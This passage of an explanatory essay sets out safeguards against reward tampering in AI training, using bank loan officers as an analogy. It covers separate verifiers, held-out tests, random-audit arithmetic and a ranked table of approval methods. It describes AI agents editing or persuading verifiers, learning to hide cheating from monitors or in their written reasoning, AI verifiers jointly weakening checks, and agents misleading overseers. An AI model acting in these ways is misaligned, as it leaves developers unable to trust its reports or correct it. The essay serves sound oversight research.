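The simplest safeguard is to separate the agent from the verifier. A bank can have another department approve top-up loans and keep the default records. A developer can store logs where the system it is training cannot edit them. In the grid game, it would be enough to mount the camera where no box could block it.

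Separating the verifier from the agent stops the agent from changing the verifier's records, but the agent can still persuade the verifier. The auditors in Pyzoha's experiment were all outsiders, but executives with large bonuses resisted more when the auditor lacked industry experience. A verifier also has to understand the work well enough to reject a plausible objection.

The agent may also control the quantity that the verifier measures. Even if records of missed payments are secure, a borrower with a top-up loan will still appear up to date. The bank would do better to also record the borrower's total debt, which a top-up loan increases. Likewise, a board can look at cash flow and research spending alongside profit.

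Christiano accepts that good enough security might make honest work the only way to score well, but he worries that companies would then be in lasting conflict with the systems they use. If the companies also used AI systems as verifiers, several systems might weaken the checks at the same time.

### Measurements left out of training

A developer can also keep some measurements out of training and use them only to check whether training has worked. In the MONA programming experiment, for example, separate tests exposed the bad programs.

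A single monitor can be badly misleading. In the loan-application experiment, the penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the ordinary RL agent was using nationality to decide.

The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide anything. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still did not mention it. They think the agent was already inclined to avoid the subject. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can miss a problem, but it does little to show that training against a monitor causes concealment.

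Farquhar and colleagues expect more capable systems to learn concealment. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills most bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Lindner raised a similar concern about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could remove the visible signs of cheating while the cheating continues.

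A measurement can influence the final system even if the developer never uses it as a reward. Suppose a separate test misses 5% of tampering systems, and the developer trains a new version every time one fails. If every version tampers, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

After a failure, the developer should therefore find out how the system tampered, repair the task that rewarded it and restart from a copy of the system made before the tampering began. If the developer just retrains until a version passes, passing the test is no longer good evidence that the tampering has stopped.

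Banks find it harder to keep a measurement separate. Once a bank cuts someone's bonus because of a secret test, everyone will know about the test. A bank can still use separate measurements to judge its bonus scheme as a whole, for example by tracking what happens to loans after the bonuses vest.

### Random audits

An audit is harder to prepare for if the agent doesn't know which work the verifier will examine. Suppose a loan officer can hide one default and so keep a $600 fee and avoid a $1,200 deduction. If the bank discovers the tampering, the officer loses $60,000 in unpaid bonuses. Hiding the default stops being worthwhile when

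q × $60,000 > (1 − q) × $1,800

which requires a chance of discovery q above 2.9%. If an auditor recognises tampering 80% of the time, the bank has to audit about 3.6% of the loans. If the auditor recognises it only 10% of the time, the bank has to audit 29%. If the figure is 2%, auditing every loan is not enough.

Better auditors can therefore be worth more than additional audits, which fits Pyzoha's results. The calculation also depends on the officer having a large amount of unpaid money to lose. An officer with only $5,000 left to lose would have to face a 26% chance of discovery to be deterred, so the bank would have to audit a third of the loans even with the best of these auditors.

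Rare audits may not be enough to deter an AI system from tampering, even though the trainer can make the penalty as large as it likes. Christiano's objection applies here too, because training on the audit results also teaches the system what auditors can recognise. A developer can still use audits to estimate how common tampering is if it keeps the results out of training. If it audits 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds no tampering, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, provided the auditors recognise every case. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 2%.

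### Simulated and predicted outcomes

The last safeguard is to judge an action by its predicted outcome, so that the agent cannot tamper with the real one. This protection depends on who makes the prediction. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
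| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can mislead the overseer about the current step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing the cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulator |
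| Waits for the real result | The agent has the same reasons to tamper as under ordinary RL |

The first method costs the most in lost performance, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases.

In the fifth method, a simulator that leaves out part of the world also leaves out any cheat that relies on that part. If a simulated company has no log files, for example, the agent gains nothing in training by trying to edit them. Making the simulator more realistic improves its predictions but can also add new ways to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues have not tested the whole ranking in a realistic setting, and Lindner said that choosing the approval signal remained an unsolved problem.
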